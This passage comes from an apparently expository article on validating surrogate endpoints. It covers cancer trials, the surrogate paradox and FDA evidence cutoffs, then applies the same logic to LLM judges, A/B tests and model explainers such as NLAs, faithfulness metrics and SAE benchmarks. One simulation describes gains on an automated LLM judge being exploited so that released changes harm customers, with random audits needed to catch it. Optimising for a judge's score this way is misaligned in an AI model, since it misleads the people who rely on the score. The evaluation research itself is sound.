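which gives a threshold of 4.9 points. The 7.1 mmHg figure for blood pressure drugs and stroke is a threshold of this kind.

The threshold is easier to use than R² because doctors can compare it with the effects of real drugs. If the best drugs lower the marker by only 4 points, a threshold of 4.9 makes the surrogate useless for those drugs. This can happen even when the trial-level R² is close to 1, because a few small trials leave a lot of uncertainty about the relationship. Molenberghs and colleagues recommend looking for a threshold well within the range of effects seen in past trials.

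### Two surrogates in breast cancer

Some patients with breast cancer receive drugs to shrink the tumour before surgery. Afterwards, a pathologist examines the removed tissue and sometimes finds no invasive cancer, which is called a pathological complete response. Doctors know this result within months, but it can take years to learn whether the cancer will return.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) compares this surrogate with another from breast cancer research, disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. The paper considers the use of disease-free survival in trials of drugs given after surgery against HER2, a protein that some breast tumours produce in excess.

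| | Tumour disappearance before surgery | Disease-free survival in HER2-positive cancer |
|---|---|---|
| True endpoint | Event-free survival | Overall survival |
| Evidence | 12 trials, 11,955 patients | 8 trials, 21,480 patients |
| Individual-level association | Hazard ratio 0.44 | Correlation 0.90 |
| Trial-level R² | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| 95 percent confidence interval for R² | 0 to 0.25 | 0.67 to 1 |

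Individual patients whose tumour disappeared had, at any given time, less than half the rate of recurrence, death and similar events of patients with remaining cancer (hazard ratio 0.44). But trials in which the new drug made more tumours disappear didn't reliably show a larger improvement in event-free survival. Differences in the drug's effect on the surrogate, tumour disappearance, accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in that improvement between trials.

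Buyse and colleagues give several possible reasons. Patients with less aggressive disease may be more likely both to lose their tumour and to remain well, so the two outcomes go together even if one doesn't cause the other. A drug may also affect survival in ways unrelated to the tumour in the breast. Finally, doctors may give stronger treatment after surgery to patients whose tumour didn't disappear. More patients in the arm with the less effective initial drug will then receive it, and the two arms may end up with similar survival. In that case the trial-level relationship can vanish even if the surrogate lies directly on the path from treatment to survival.

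Critics of the analysis point out that it covered only twelve trials, which compared very different treatments and didn't select patients by the molecular type of their tumour. Some researchers argued that the strong association among patients was enough to accept the surrogate anyway. Buyse and colleagues are right to reject this, because the weaknesses of the trial-level analysis at most leave the question open and don't turn a correlation among patients into evidence about the effects of drugs.

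The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts tumour disappearance as grounds for accelerated approval, but requires evidence of long-term benefit before full approval. Buyse and colleagues call this policy statistically ambiguous, because nobody has demonstrated trial-level surrogacy, but think it is clinically defensible. Doctors can still use tumour disappearance to decide which patients might need more treatment, provided that randomised trials test whether changing the treatment helps.

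Disease-free survival did much better at the trial level, although the analysis left out one trial with unusual results. It has a built-in advantage because it counts deaths as events and so partly overlaps with overall survival. It still saves a lot of time, because in these trials it took about 6 years for 20 percent of patients to have a recurrence or die, and about 13 years for 20 percent to die.

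### The surrogate paradox

Tumour disappearance was a poor guide to the size of a drug's benefit. In CAST, the surrogate was wrong about the direction of the drugs' effect. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways it can arise.

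A treatment can improve the surrogate and still do direct harm. A drug might prevent 10 deaths per 1,000 patients by improving the surrogate but cause 30 by damaging the heart in some other way, for a net increase of 20. The excess deaths from arrhythmia in CAST would fit this pattern, but the trial didn't establish how the drugs caused them.

A common cause of the surrogate and the outcome can also mislead researchers. A badly scarred heart might produce extra beats and also be more likely to stop. Patients with more extra beats would then die more often, but suppressing the beats wouldn't repair the scar. This would explain why a drug has no benefit, but additional deaths would require some harm, either from the drug itself or from the change in the surrogate. Harm from the change in the surrogate is easy to overlook because it could occur in every patient while the common cause makes the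 change look beneficial in any comparison between patients.

The remaining cause is that the treatment improves the surrogate in some patients and affects the outcome in others. This can reverse the result even when the drug has no direct effect on survival and improving the surrogate helps on average. Imagine a trial in which a blood marker is either normal or raised. In 60 percent of patients, the drug brings a raised marker down to normal, but their chance of survival is 80 percent whether the marker is normal or raised. In the other 40 percent, the marker is normal on placebo and raised on the drug. Their chance of survival is 95 percent when the marker is normal and 60 percent when it is raised.

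| | Placebo (1,000 patients) | Drug (1,000 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal marker | 400 patients, 380 survive (95%) | 600 patients, 480 survive (80%) |
| Raised marker | 600 patients, 480 survive (80%) | 400 patients, 240 survive (60%) |
| Total deaths | 140 | 280 |

The drug increases the number of patients with a normal marker from 400 to 600. With or without the drug, patients with a normal marker survive more often than those with a raised one. But the drug doubles the number of deaths, because it normalises the marker in patients whose survival does not depend on it and raises it in patients whose survival does. A better experiment on the marker would not have revealed this. If researchers could set everyone's marker to normal, 860 of 1,000 patients would survive, compared with 720 if they set everyone's to raised. They would correctly conclude that a normal marker is better on average,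 but they would be wrong to infer that the drug helps.

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues warn that a surrogate can pass the usual causal tests within one trial and still produce the paradox. Evidence from several trials gives better protection, because it includes the treatments' actual effects on the outcome. If ΔS and ΔT are a treatment's effects on the surrogate and the true endpoint, with positive numbers meaning benefit, researchers can use past trials to estimate the probability of the dangerous combination in a new one:

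P(ΔS > 0 and ΔT < 0)

This probability depends on how large the effects are and how closely they are related. When treatments usually have small benefits, a result slightly worse than predicted is already a harm, so some risk remains even with a strong trial-level correlation. The risk can be low despite a weak correlation if the benefits are large. The same method can also give the smallest effect on the surrogate that keeps the probability of harm below a chosen limit. The risk can differ between groups of patients. If older patients are more prone to the paradox, for example, a surrogate that worked in trials of younger people could fail in a trial that enrols mostly older ones. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues extend the calculation to account for such differences.

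### Deciding whether the evidence is good enough

Past trials are useful only if the next one resembles them. Stuart Baker, a biostatistician at the US National Cancer Institute, proposed five criteria that combine the statistical evidence with judgements about this resemblance:

1. The cost in sample size is acceptable. Predicting the true endpoint adds uncertainty, so a trial that relies on the surrogate needs more patients to estimate the benefit as precisely. The sample size multiplier is the number it needs divided by the number that a trial of the true endpoint would need.
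2. The surrogate can separate good treatments from poor ones. To check this, the researcher takes the difference between the largest and smallest benefits that the surrogate predicts across the past trials, and divides it by the width of the prediction band. The result should be greater than 1.
3. The new treatment works by a biological mechanism similar to that of the treatments in the past trials.
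4. Patients will receive similar further treatment after doctors have measured the surrogate.
5. There is little risk of serious side effects that appear only after that point.

The first two come from a regression of the effects on the true endpoint against the effects on the surrogate. The line has to pass through the origin, so that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate has no predicted effect on the true endpoint. It then doesn't matter which of two treatments researchers label as the control. In an invented example with six trials, the multiplier is 1.61 and the separation score is 1.18. A trial using that surrogate would need 61 percent more patients, which might be worthwhile if it finished several years earlier.

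No calculation can settle the other three criteria. A trial that stops once it has measured the surrogate will miss side effects that develop later, so researchers have to judge that risk from what they know about the drug. Changes in later treatment have caused problems in practice. In advanced colorectal cancer, an analysis of 10 trials from a period when all second-line treatments were based on fluorouracil found that progression-free survival predicted overall survival with a trial-level R² of 0.98. Buyse and colleagues contrast this with a more recent analysis of 22 trials, in which the surrogate was defined the same way but the R² was only 0.46. They suggest that such declines are partly due to the growing number of effective treatments available after the cancer progresses.

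The FDA distinguishes candidate surrogates, surrogates that are reasonably likely to predict benefit, and fully validated surrogates. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (Ge, Shohoudi et al., 2026) reports that the agency has published no official guidance on how much statistical evidence each category requires. Researchers choose their own cutoffs. One team wanted to use a test for remaining cancer cells as a surrogate in multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. To call the test fully validated, they required at least one of two estimates of trial-level R² to exceed 0.8, neither to fall below 0.7, and the lower confidence limit to exceed 0.6. They also required an odds ratio above 3 for the association among patients, with a lower confidence limit above 1. If the trial-level evidence fell short, a strong association among patients could still qualify the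 test as reasonably likely to predict benefit.

Such cutoffs are less precise than they look. Ge and colleagues simulated groups of 10 to 30 trials with known true values. One common estimate of trial-level R² averaged about 0.70 when the true value was 0.95, and about 0.39 when it was 0.30. An excellent surrogate could therefore fail the test by a wide margin. Noise in each trial's estimated effects can contribute to such errors, and statisticians have methods to correct for it. The measure of association among individual patients had larger errors and tended to be too high, with odds ratios that were sometimes more than four times the true value on average. A team that relied on this measure because the trial-level evidence was weak could therefore be using the less accurate of the two.

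*A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) grades each analysis with a letter, A or B, for data quality and a point total. The strength of the trial-level association is worth up to 8 points, and that of the individual-level association only up to 2. The remaining points depend on how many trials contributed, how similar the patients' diseases were, and whether the trials defined their endpoints the same way. Two reviewers graded each analysis separately before agreeing on a score.

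They applied the system to 39 evaluations of 12 possible surrogates for overall survival in colorectal cancer. Only disease-free survival, which trials use after surgery to remove the tumour, consistently did well, with scores of at least A18 and a median trial-level R² of 0.92. For advanced cancer, the median R² was 0.55 for progression-free survival and 0.33 for the share of patients whose tumours shrank. Scores for progression-free survival ranged from B6 to A15, so a researcher's view of it could depend heavily on which analysis they read.

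## Applying the surrogate test to explainers

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify and treats each product change as a trial, uses the example of a customer-support agent built on a language model. Before releasing a new prompt for the agent, the team can have another language model judge whether each reply resolves the customer's ticket. But the team ultimately wants to know whether customers' problems stay resolved for seven days without human help. Measuring that takes an A/B test, in which the company randomly gives some customers the old version and others the new one.

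He wants a rule that uses the automatic test to decide whether to release a change, drop it or send it to an A/B test. Teams usually check an automatic test by comparing its verdicts with human judgements of the same replies. To release changes on the test alone, the team also needs to know whether changes that raise the test score help customers. That requires a record of past changes, with each one's measured effect on the test score and on customers.

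### Why neither kind of surrogacy implies the other

Schultzberg's proof that individual-level and trial-level surrogacy are independent uses two invented sets of trials. In one set, the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, but the strength and direction of that link differ between trials. This set contains four equally common kinds of trial.

| Effect on the surrogate | Change in the outcome per point of surrogate | Effect on the outcome |
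|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Each of these trials meets the strict individual-level condition, because once we know a person's surrogate value, also knowing their treatment doesn't help us predict their outcome. But treatments that raise the surrogate by 2 points help half the time and harm half the time, and so do treatments that raise it by 1 point. We therefore can't use the size of the effect on the surrogate to predict the effect on the outcome.

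In the other set, the treatment adds the same amount to the surrogate and to the outcome, and each also has its own random variation. The two effects match exactly in every trial, so trial-level surrogacy is perfect. Suppose the treatment adds 2 points, and a treated person and an untreated person both have a surrogate value of 1. The treated person's value is lower than expected by chance, and the untreated person's is higher. Their expected outcomes are still 2 and 0, so knowing who was treated still helps predict the outcome, and the individual-level condition fails.

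### Noise and biased judges

Even with a good record of past changes, noise can hide a useful surrogate. An automatic test covers a limited number of tasks and an A/B test a limited number of customers, so both measured effects differ from the true ones. In Schultzberg's worked case, the true effects on the automatic test have a variance of 4 across changes and measurement error adds 1, so 80 percent of the observed variance is real. For the effects on customers, the true variance is 0.09 and error adds another 0.09, so only half is real. If the true trial-level R² is 0.6, the team will see

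observed R² = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

and might discard a test that works fairly well.

The team corrects for measurement error by subtracting the error variances from the measured variances before calculating R². The squared covariance of the two effects is 0.216 in this example, and measurement errors don't change the covariance on average if they are unrelated to each other. The correction therefore raises R² from 0.216 ÷ (5 × 0.18) = 0.24 to 0.216 ÷ (4 × 0.09) = 0.6. In simulated records of 200 changes, with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both measurements, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average. The corrected estimate was too high by only 0.03 on average, although a typical one was still off by about 0.17.

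The correction can make the R² estimate less accurate if the errors in the test score and the outcome are correlated. This correlation can arise when a team calculates both from the same customer sessions, because an unusually easy batch of sessions raises both. When the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the corrected R² averaged 0.86, although the true value was 0.60. With a correlation of 0.5, it averaged 0.98.

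Using a language model as the judge can introduce a bias that more data won't remove. Suppose the judge passes 90 percent of good replies and 5 percent of bad ones, and a new prompt raises the share of good replies from 63 to 65 percent. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, the pass rate rises by 1.7 points, which is too small a gain but in the right direction. If the judge passes only 87 percent of the good replies from the new version, perhaps because they are written in a different style, the pass rate falls by 0.25 points even though the share of good replies has risen.

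| | Good replies | Replies the judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 63% | 0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37 = 58.55% |
| New version | 65% | 0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 58.30% |

The judge's scores fall slightly when the new version is better. Testing more replies would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. Schultzberg notes that language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves, which is one known cause of such bias. A team can estimate the bias by having people label a sample of replies from both versions.

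### A weak result and the need for audits

Schultzberg tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a media site that ran experiments showing readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. After exclusions, he had 183 experiments and used one pair of headlines from each.

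The corrected R² was 0.023. Noise can't explain such a low value, since he estimated that even the uncorrected figure would keep about 68 percent of the true value. The rule he fitted would have approved a headline without an A/B test only if its rating rose by 134 points on the 100-point scale, so all 183 headlines needed a test. The result isn't very surprising, because a clear headline may give readers less reason to click. He acknowledges this mismatch and presents the case as an example of the rule approving nothing when the evidence is weak.

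A strong relationship can also stop holding after a team starts relying on it. Once the team releases changes because of their test scores, it stops running A/B tests on those changes. In the support-agent example, the team's rule is to release any change that raises the test score by at least 2.94 points, drop any that lowers it by at least 3.02, and A/B test the rest. Schultzberg proves that the results of those A/B tests are compatible with any share of the released changes being harmful, from none to all.

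He simulated a case in which large gains on the automatic test begin to hurt customers instead of helping them, as might happen if developers learned to exploit the judge. The share of released changes that did no good or caused harm rose to 31 percent, although the rule was supposed to keep it below 10 percent. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of simulated runs. When the team also ran A/B tests on a random 40 percent of the changes it was releasing, it detected the problem in 96 percent of runs, after a median of 3.5 rounds of releases. These audits have to continue for as long as the team uses the rule, because gains on the automatic test could stop helping customers at any time.

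### A validation study for explainers

Researchers could validate an internal agreement score by applying Schultzberg's method to explainers. The design below is a proposal, not a published study.

Each data point would be a comparison of two explainers, such as an NLA trained with a new recipe and one trained with the old recipe. It gives two numbers, the change in mean agreement (ΔA) and the change in faithfulness (ΔF). Measuring ΔF requires a stated test for each kind of claim. For claims about the input text, ΔF could be the change in the share of claims that are true. For causal claims, it could be the change in how often an intervention has the effect the explanation predicts.

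Before collecting any data, the researcher should decide which changes belong in the same class. Longer training, a different reward and a different starting model could each have their own relationship between ΔA and ΔF, and pooling them can make a useless score look good. In Schultzberg's illustration, the surrogate predicts nothing within either of two classes, but the pooled R² is 0.81 because changes in one class tend to improve both measures and changes in the other tend to worsen both. A study of explainers could get a similarly misleading R² by pooling repairs to broken recipes, which improve both measures, with cuts to training time, which worsen them. That high R² wouldn't help a developer choose between two good recipes.

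The researcher should also measure ΔA and ΔF on different explanations, drawn at random from the same pool of questions. If both come from the same explanations, a sample with many easy passages could raise agreement and truth together, and such correlated errors inflate the corrected R². Alternatively, the researcher can use explanations measured on both to estimate the covariance of the errors, and subtract that as well.

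Measuring ΔF precisely enough requires checking many claims. Suppose the true values of ΔF vary between comparisons with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and about half of all claims are true. If the researcher checks 1,000 independent claims from each explainer, the error in ΔF has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and only 64 percent of the observed variance in ΔF comes from variation in its true value. Checking 4,000 claims from each explainer raises this to 88 percent.

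A cheap judge can do part of this work if the researcher corrects its mistakes. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, study methods that combine many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. Suppose a language model judges 10,000 explanations from one explainer and passes 70 percent of them. The researcher then takes a further random sample of 500, of which the judge passes 72 percent, and a careful check finds that 60 percent are true. The judge's figures suggest that this sample is slightly better than average, so the estimate becomes

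60 − (72 − 70) = 58 percent.

Ji and colleagues improve on this simple version by first using the checked sample to learn how the judge's verdicts relate to the truth. They show that in large samples the resulting estimate is at least as precise as one from the checked sample alone, even if the judge is poor.

Each explainer needs its own checked sample, because the judge may be less accurate on one explainer's style. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar danger in medicine in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*. An AI model might predict heart failure very well from electrocardiograms of untreated patients, yet miss the effect of a drug that acts through something an electrocardiogram doesn't show. A judge trained on explanations from an old recipe could likewise fail on a new one. Dean and colleagues recommend using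 a small number of observed outcomes to correct the bias.

The study would probably need a few hundred comparisons. In Schultzberg's simulations, the true R² was 0.6 and the team wanted no more than 5 percent of released changes to be useless or harmful. With 100 past changes, 20 percent of the simulated records produced a rule that exceeded this limit, compared with 13 percent with 200 changes and 6 percent with 400.

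Comparing every explainer with every other does not solve this problem. Twenty explainers give 190 pairs, but the differences between 19 of them and the twentieth determine all the others. The Upworthy analysis kept only one pair of headlines per experiment for the same reason. Training hundreds of NLAs on a large model would be expensive, so a first study would have to use small target models and short training runs, and its results might not hold for larger models.

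The study should also include recipes that failed to raise agreement. Researchers are less likely to publish these, and leaving them out can make agreement look like a better surrogate than it is. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the record contains only changes that passed an earlier screen on the surrogate, and the corrected estimate of R² is 1 when the true value is 0.6. The screen removes so much of the variation that subtracting the usual amount of noise leaves too little, which inflates the estimate.

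Finally, the researcher should use the fitted relationship to predict ΔF for comparisons that weren't used to fit it. Suppose the relationship predicts 4 more percentage points of true claims for each 0.1 gain in agreement. Three new comparisons raise agreement by 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, so the predicted gains are 2, 4 and 8 points. If the measured gains are 1, 2 and 4, the score predicts the right direction but twice the measured gain. Schultzberg's version of this check plots the measured effects against the predicted ones and fits a line, which should have a slope of 1 and pass through zero, allowing for noise. It would make sense to hold out all the comparisons on some target models, since developers will want to use the score on models that weren't in the study.

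Passing this check still doesn't guarantee safe decisions. In another simulation, one change in five came from a hidden group in which the surrogate was only weakly related to the outcome. The estimated R² was close to the true value (0.34 against 0.33), but 26 percent of the released changes were useless or harmful, against a limit of 10 percent. An explainer's developer would therefore also need ongoing audits that test faithfulness directly on a random share of the changes that the agreement score approves.

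A researcher might try to combine several agreement scores into a better one by finding the combination that best predicts which explanations are true. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) shows that the equivalent approach in medicine can fail. If a factor such as a patient's age affects both the surrogate and the outcome, the combination may rely on an association that the treatment doesn't change. For explanations, the difficulty of the passage could be such a factor. Margueritte and colleagues instead look for the combination whose treatment effects are closest to the effects on the true outcome, both on average and within different groups of patients. Matching a single average is too easy, because a researcher can rescale almost any measurement that the treatment affects until the two averages agree.

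### Three explainers

The two kinds of evidence can conflict, as in this invented example. Explainers A, B and C describe the same target model. Their mean agreement scores are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and 60, 50 and 40 percent of their explanations, respectively, are true. Yet within each explainer, an explanation that scores 0.1 higher is 10 percentage points more likely to be true.

| Explainer | Mean agreement | True overall | True at a score of 0.5 | True at a score of 0.6 | True at a score of 0.7 |
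|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 60% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| B | 0.6 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| C | 0.7 | 40% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

An auditor who uses explainer A can rely on the score to some extent. Explanations that score 0.7 are true 80 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for all of A's explanations. The score is just as helpful for sorting B's or C's explanations.

A developer who used the score to choose between explainers would pick C, the worst of the three. Replacing A with C raises mean agreement by 0.2 and lowers the truth rate by 20 points. The switch would also cause problems for the auditor, because only 40 percent of explanations with a score of 0.7 would now be true.

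Across the three explainers, mean agreement and the truth rate have a correlation of −1, so R² is 1. Reporting only R² would make the agreement score look ideal, even though explainers with higher agreement have lower truth rates, so the study has to report the slope as well. Three explainers also provide only two independent comparisons, so adding a fourth could completely change the result.

Pooling all the explanations in one analysis answers neither question. With equal numbers from each explainer, the result depends on how widely scores vary within an explainer, even if the explainers' merits stay the same. If the standard deviation within each explainer is 0.1, explanations that score 0.1 higher are true 2 percentage points more often in the pooled data, but if it is 0.05, they are true 4.5 percentage points less often.

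NLAs could produce this pattern if difficult passages lowered both agreement and the truth of the explanations, while each new training recipe led to more false statements. The pattern is less extreme if we treat the NLA training runs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues as trials, since FVE rose while the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat.

### Faithfulness metrics on edited models

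The best direct test of the metrics used for written explanations provides individual-level evidence. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave models false facts in order to know which explanation was faithful. They made one version of a model treat Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both versions should answer no to the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. The explanation that she is a researcher is faithful only to the first version. For that version, a good metric should score the researcher explanation higher than the lawyer explanation.

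They ran this test with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and questions that need several steps of reasoning. In the main experiments, they supplied the false facts in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves so that each one mentioned the relevant fact. The table gives the percentage of pairs that three of the metrics ranked correctly. Guessing would get 50 percent.

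| Metric, with results for Qwen / Gemma | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 55 / 54 | 35 / 90 | 55 / 47 | 48 / 56 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 56 / 60 | 32 / 94 | 54 / 51 | 49 / 54 |
| Rewording the reasoning | 56 / 56 | 56 / 51 | 61 / 58 | 51 / 54 |
| Replacing the reasoning with filler | 82 / 28 | 55 / 55 | 43 / 27 | 52 / 47 |

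CC-SHAP, which compares the words that influence an answer with those that influence its explanation, is the only internal agreement score in the test. On three of the four tasks, it ranked between 47 and 60 percent of pairs correctly, which is little better than guessing. On the fourth, analogies, it scored 90 and 94 percent for Gemma and low for Qwen, but the edits to the models seem to have failed on this task. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one, and on analogies this happened less than half the time. The labels may therefore be wrong, which makes the analogy scores for both Gemma and Qwen weak evidence about CC-SHAP.

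The rewording test was the most reliable, beating chance by a statistically significant margin in five of its eight results. The filler test did very well for Qwen on fact-checking and very badly for Gemma. No metric did significantly better than chance on multi-step questions. Larger Qwen models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed no consistent improvement on the four metrics tried. CC-SHAP was too slow to include.

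Two other metrics scored close to zero. Predicting the model's answer from its explanation ranked at most 8 percent of pairs correctly, and the word-insertion test ranked none correctly. These scores make the metrics look much worse than they are, because their coarse grades often produce ties between the two explanations, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. For Qwen on fact-checking, the yes-or-no version of the filler test scored 0.8 percent, while a graded version scored 82 percent.

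These results concern pairs of explanations for one model, so even a perfect result for CC-SHAP wouldn't have shown whether a training method that raises the CC-SHAP score makes explanations more faithful.

### Similarity and behaviour

Researchers have compared representational similarity with behaviour for longer. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued that a good similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. For each set of networks or layers, they took the most accurate one as a reference and checked whether those less similar to it, by the measure being tested, also differed more from it in accuracy.

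They found that CKA could miss a serious loss of information. They took the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, and deleted its directions of variation, starting with the smallest. They had to delete 97 percent of the directions before CKA showed a larger change than the ordinary difference between two training runs. By then, a probe's accuracy at telling whether a film review was positive had fallen from 80 to 63 percent, where guessing would give 50. Orthogonal Procrustes, an older measure that rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, passed the same threshold when the probe's accuracy had fallen to 70 percent.

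The correlations with behaviour depended heavily on the kind of change. The table gives rank correlations between distance and difference in accuracy for the language models.

| What varied | Behaviour | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and training run | Probe for the tone of film reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Deleted directions and training run | Probe for the tone of film reviews | 0.75 | 0.86 |
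| Fine-tuning run | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Whole training run | Accuracy on sentences with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Whole training run | Accuracy on sentences with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Both measures easily distinguished early layers from late ones but were poor at predicting how separately trained networks would differ on unusual inputs. The second task is closer to what someone choosing between explainers needs.

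*ReSi* (2024) tests 24 similarity measures on sets of models designed so that researchers know in advance which ones should be similar. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes experiments in which researchers altered several layers of a network to produce CKA scores chosen beforehand, with little change in the network's behaviour. A change in CKA therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a change in behaviour.

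Ding's data points compare networks, so they are closer in form to trial-level than to individual-level evidence. But Ding and colleagues used the size of each difference in accuracy and ignored its direction, and their true endpoint was the networks' behaviour. None of the networks explained anything, so the results can't show whether an explainer whose activations resemble the target's gives more faithful explanations.

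### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

The closest thing to a trial-level study of explainers is about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break activations down into features. Developers usually judge a new SAE by how well it reconstructs activations from a small number of active features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that good reconstruction needn't be informative. An SAE with unlimited features could, in theory, reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own feature, but this would explain nothing about the model.

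SAEBench compares more than 200 SAEs, trained with seven different designs, on eight measures, including practical tasks such as making a model forget dangerous biology without losing other knowledge. Gains in reconstruction didn't reliably lead to gains on the other measures. The Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested groups of features, was slightly worse at reconstruction but best on five of the eight measures at typical settings. Its advantage in separating concepts also grew with SAE size. This is trial-level evidence because it shows how changing the design affects both a proxy and the outcomes the proxy is supposed to predict.

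It is less clear that those five measures should be treated as true endpoints. Chanin (2026), who also worked on the original benchmark, tested several of them on artificial data in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. He generated activations from 16,384 known features, trained 35 SAEs on them, and calculated how closely each SAE's features matched the real ones. Each SAE thus had both a benchmark score and a known quality.

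Sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to detect a concept, did fairly well. When it used 16 features and concepts that the SAEs covered at least partly, its rank correlation with true quality was between 0.49 and 0.87. Targeted probe perturbation, which deletes the features for one class and checks that other classes are unaffected, had a correlation of −0.03 at its usual setting. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few features can remove an unwanted association from a classifier, such as one between gender and profession. Its correlation was 0.65 with 10 features deleted but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10, it scored a perfect set of features below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

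Chanin recommends against using either deletion test. Both were among the five measures on which the Matryoshka design came first, so its advantage now rests mainly on the other three. On variants of the artificial data, the correlation for spurious correlation removal at its usual setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, so a researcher who tried only one target could have concluded that the test was excellent or worthless.

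He also found that benchmarks were much better at comparing very different SAEs than similar ones. On a real model, Gemma-2-2B, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.44 for SAEs with very different designs and 0.08 for four variants of the Matryoshka design. On many benchmarks, the best-scoring variant was different in each of three training runs. Developers usually compare similar variants, so testing these benchmarks on a broad mixture of designs would make them look more useful than they are.

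Chanin's 35 SAEs come closer to the proposed design than any of the other evidence, because they include both an easily computed score and a known truth for many explainers. They still provide little evidence about explanations in words. Automated interpretation, which grades descriptions of features much as the simulation score does, needs features with meanings. The artificial features had none, so Chanin couldn't compare this score with the truth. He cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with random features matched trained ones on automated interpretation, which is a reason to doubt that a high score shows the SAE has found the model's own features.

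Sun's training experiments also provide a form of trial-level evidence for written reasoning, but only about how tests of faithfulness relate to one another. Repeating the experiments with an internal agreement score as the training target would provide some of the missing comparisons.

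## Whether explainers that resemble the model explain it better

If activation similarity predicted an explainer's faithfulness, a developer could choose an explainer without testing its explanations. The main evidence that it does comes from Li and colleagues, who trained several language models to explain the same target model. Under their privileged access hypothesis, the target should be its own best explainer. They also propose a more general version, in which an explainer does better the more its activations resemble the target's.

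### Describing features

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained explainers to describe sparse autoencoder features of Llama-3.1-8B. They inserted a feature's vector into the explainer's prompt in place of a word, asked what it meant, and trained the explainer to give the description listed in the Neuronpedia database. They then tested the explainers on 1,550 new features, on Llama's full activations from web text, and on differences between its activations for pairs of similar factual sentences. The explainers were trained only on features, so the last two tests used unfamiliar kinds of vector.

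The table gives the simulation scores of the resulting descriptions, with 100 as a perfect correlation.

| Explainer | New features | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
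| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned projection | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with no explanation training | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Label of the most similar training feature in the same layer | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |

The target and its close relatives did well on all three tests. Llama-3.1-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as the target, but it did much worse when it started from a random projection. On full activations, Qwen and both versions of the 70B explainer scored lower than a baseline that looks up the label of the most similar training feature. They probably had trouble reading the vectors at all.

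The ranking changed when Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the target. They had a language model compare each description with the database label. Gemma-2-9B scored 43.5 percent at explaining itself, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 percent and Llama-3.1-8B, an unrelated model, scored 34.5 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that the abilities Gemma gained from instruction tuning mattered more than the slight loss of similarity to the target.

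### The aligned projection

Models from different families differ in much more than their activations, so comparing them can't show that similarity causes better explanations. The two versions of the 70B explainer are a better test because they have the same architecture, size and original training.

Activations in the 70B explainer have twice as many entries as the target model's, so the explainer needs a projection to convert the target's activations to its own size. Li and colleagues trained two versions of the explainer to describe features. One started with a random projection. The other started with a projection already fitted on web text to bring each converted activation as close as possible to the 70B model's own activation at the same layer and token. Compared with the random start, the fitted start raised the simulation score from 39.5 to 45.2 on new features, from 12.6 to 33.8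 on full activations and from 12.2 to 20.6 on differences.

This is the study's only direct manipulation of agreement, and the gains are large. But fitting the projection also exposed it to full activations from FineWeb, the web collection that supplied the test activations, while the random version trained only on features. Some of the 21-point gain on full activations could come from this exposure to similar vectors. A researcher could check this by fitting the projection as before and then applying a random rotation to its output, which would keep the exposure but destroy the alignment.

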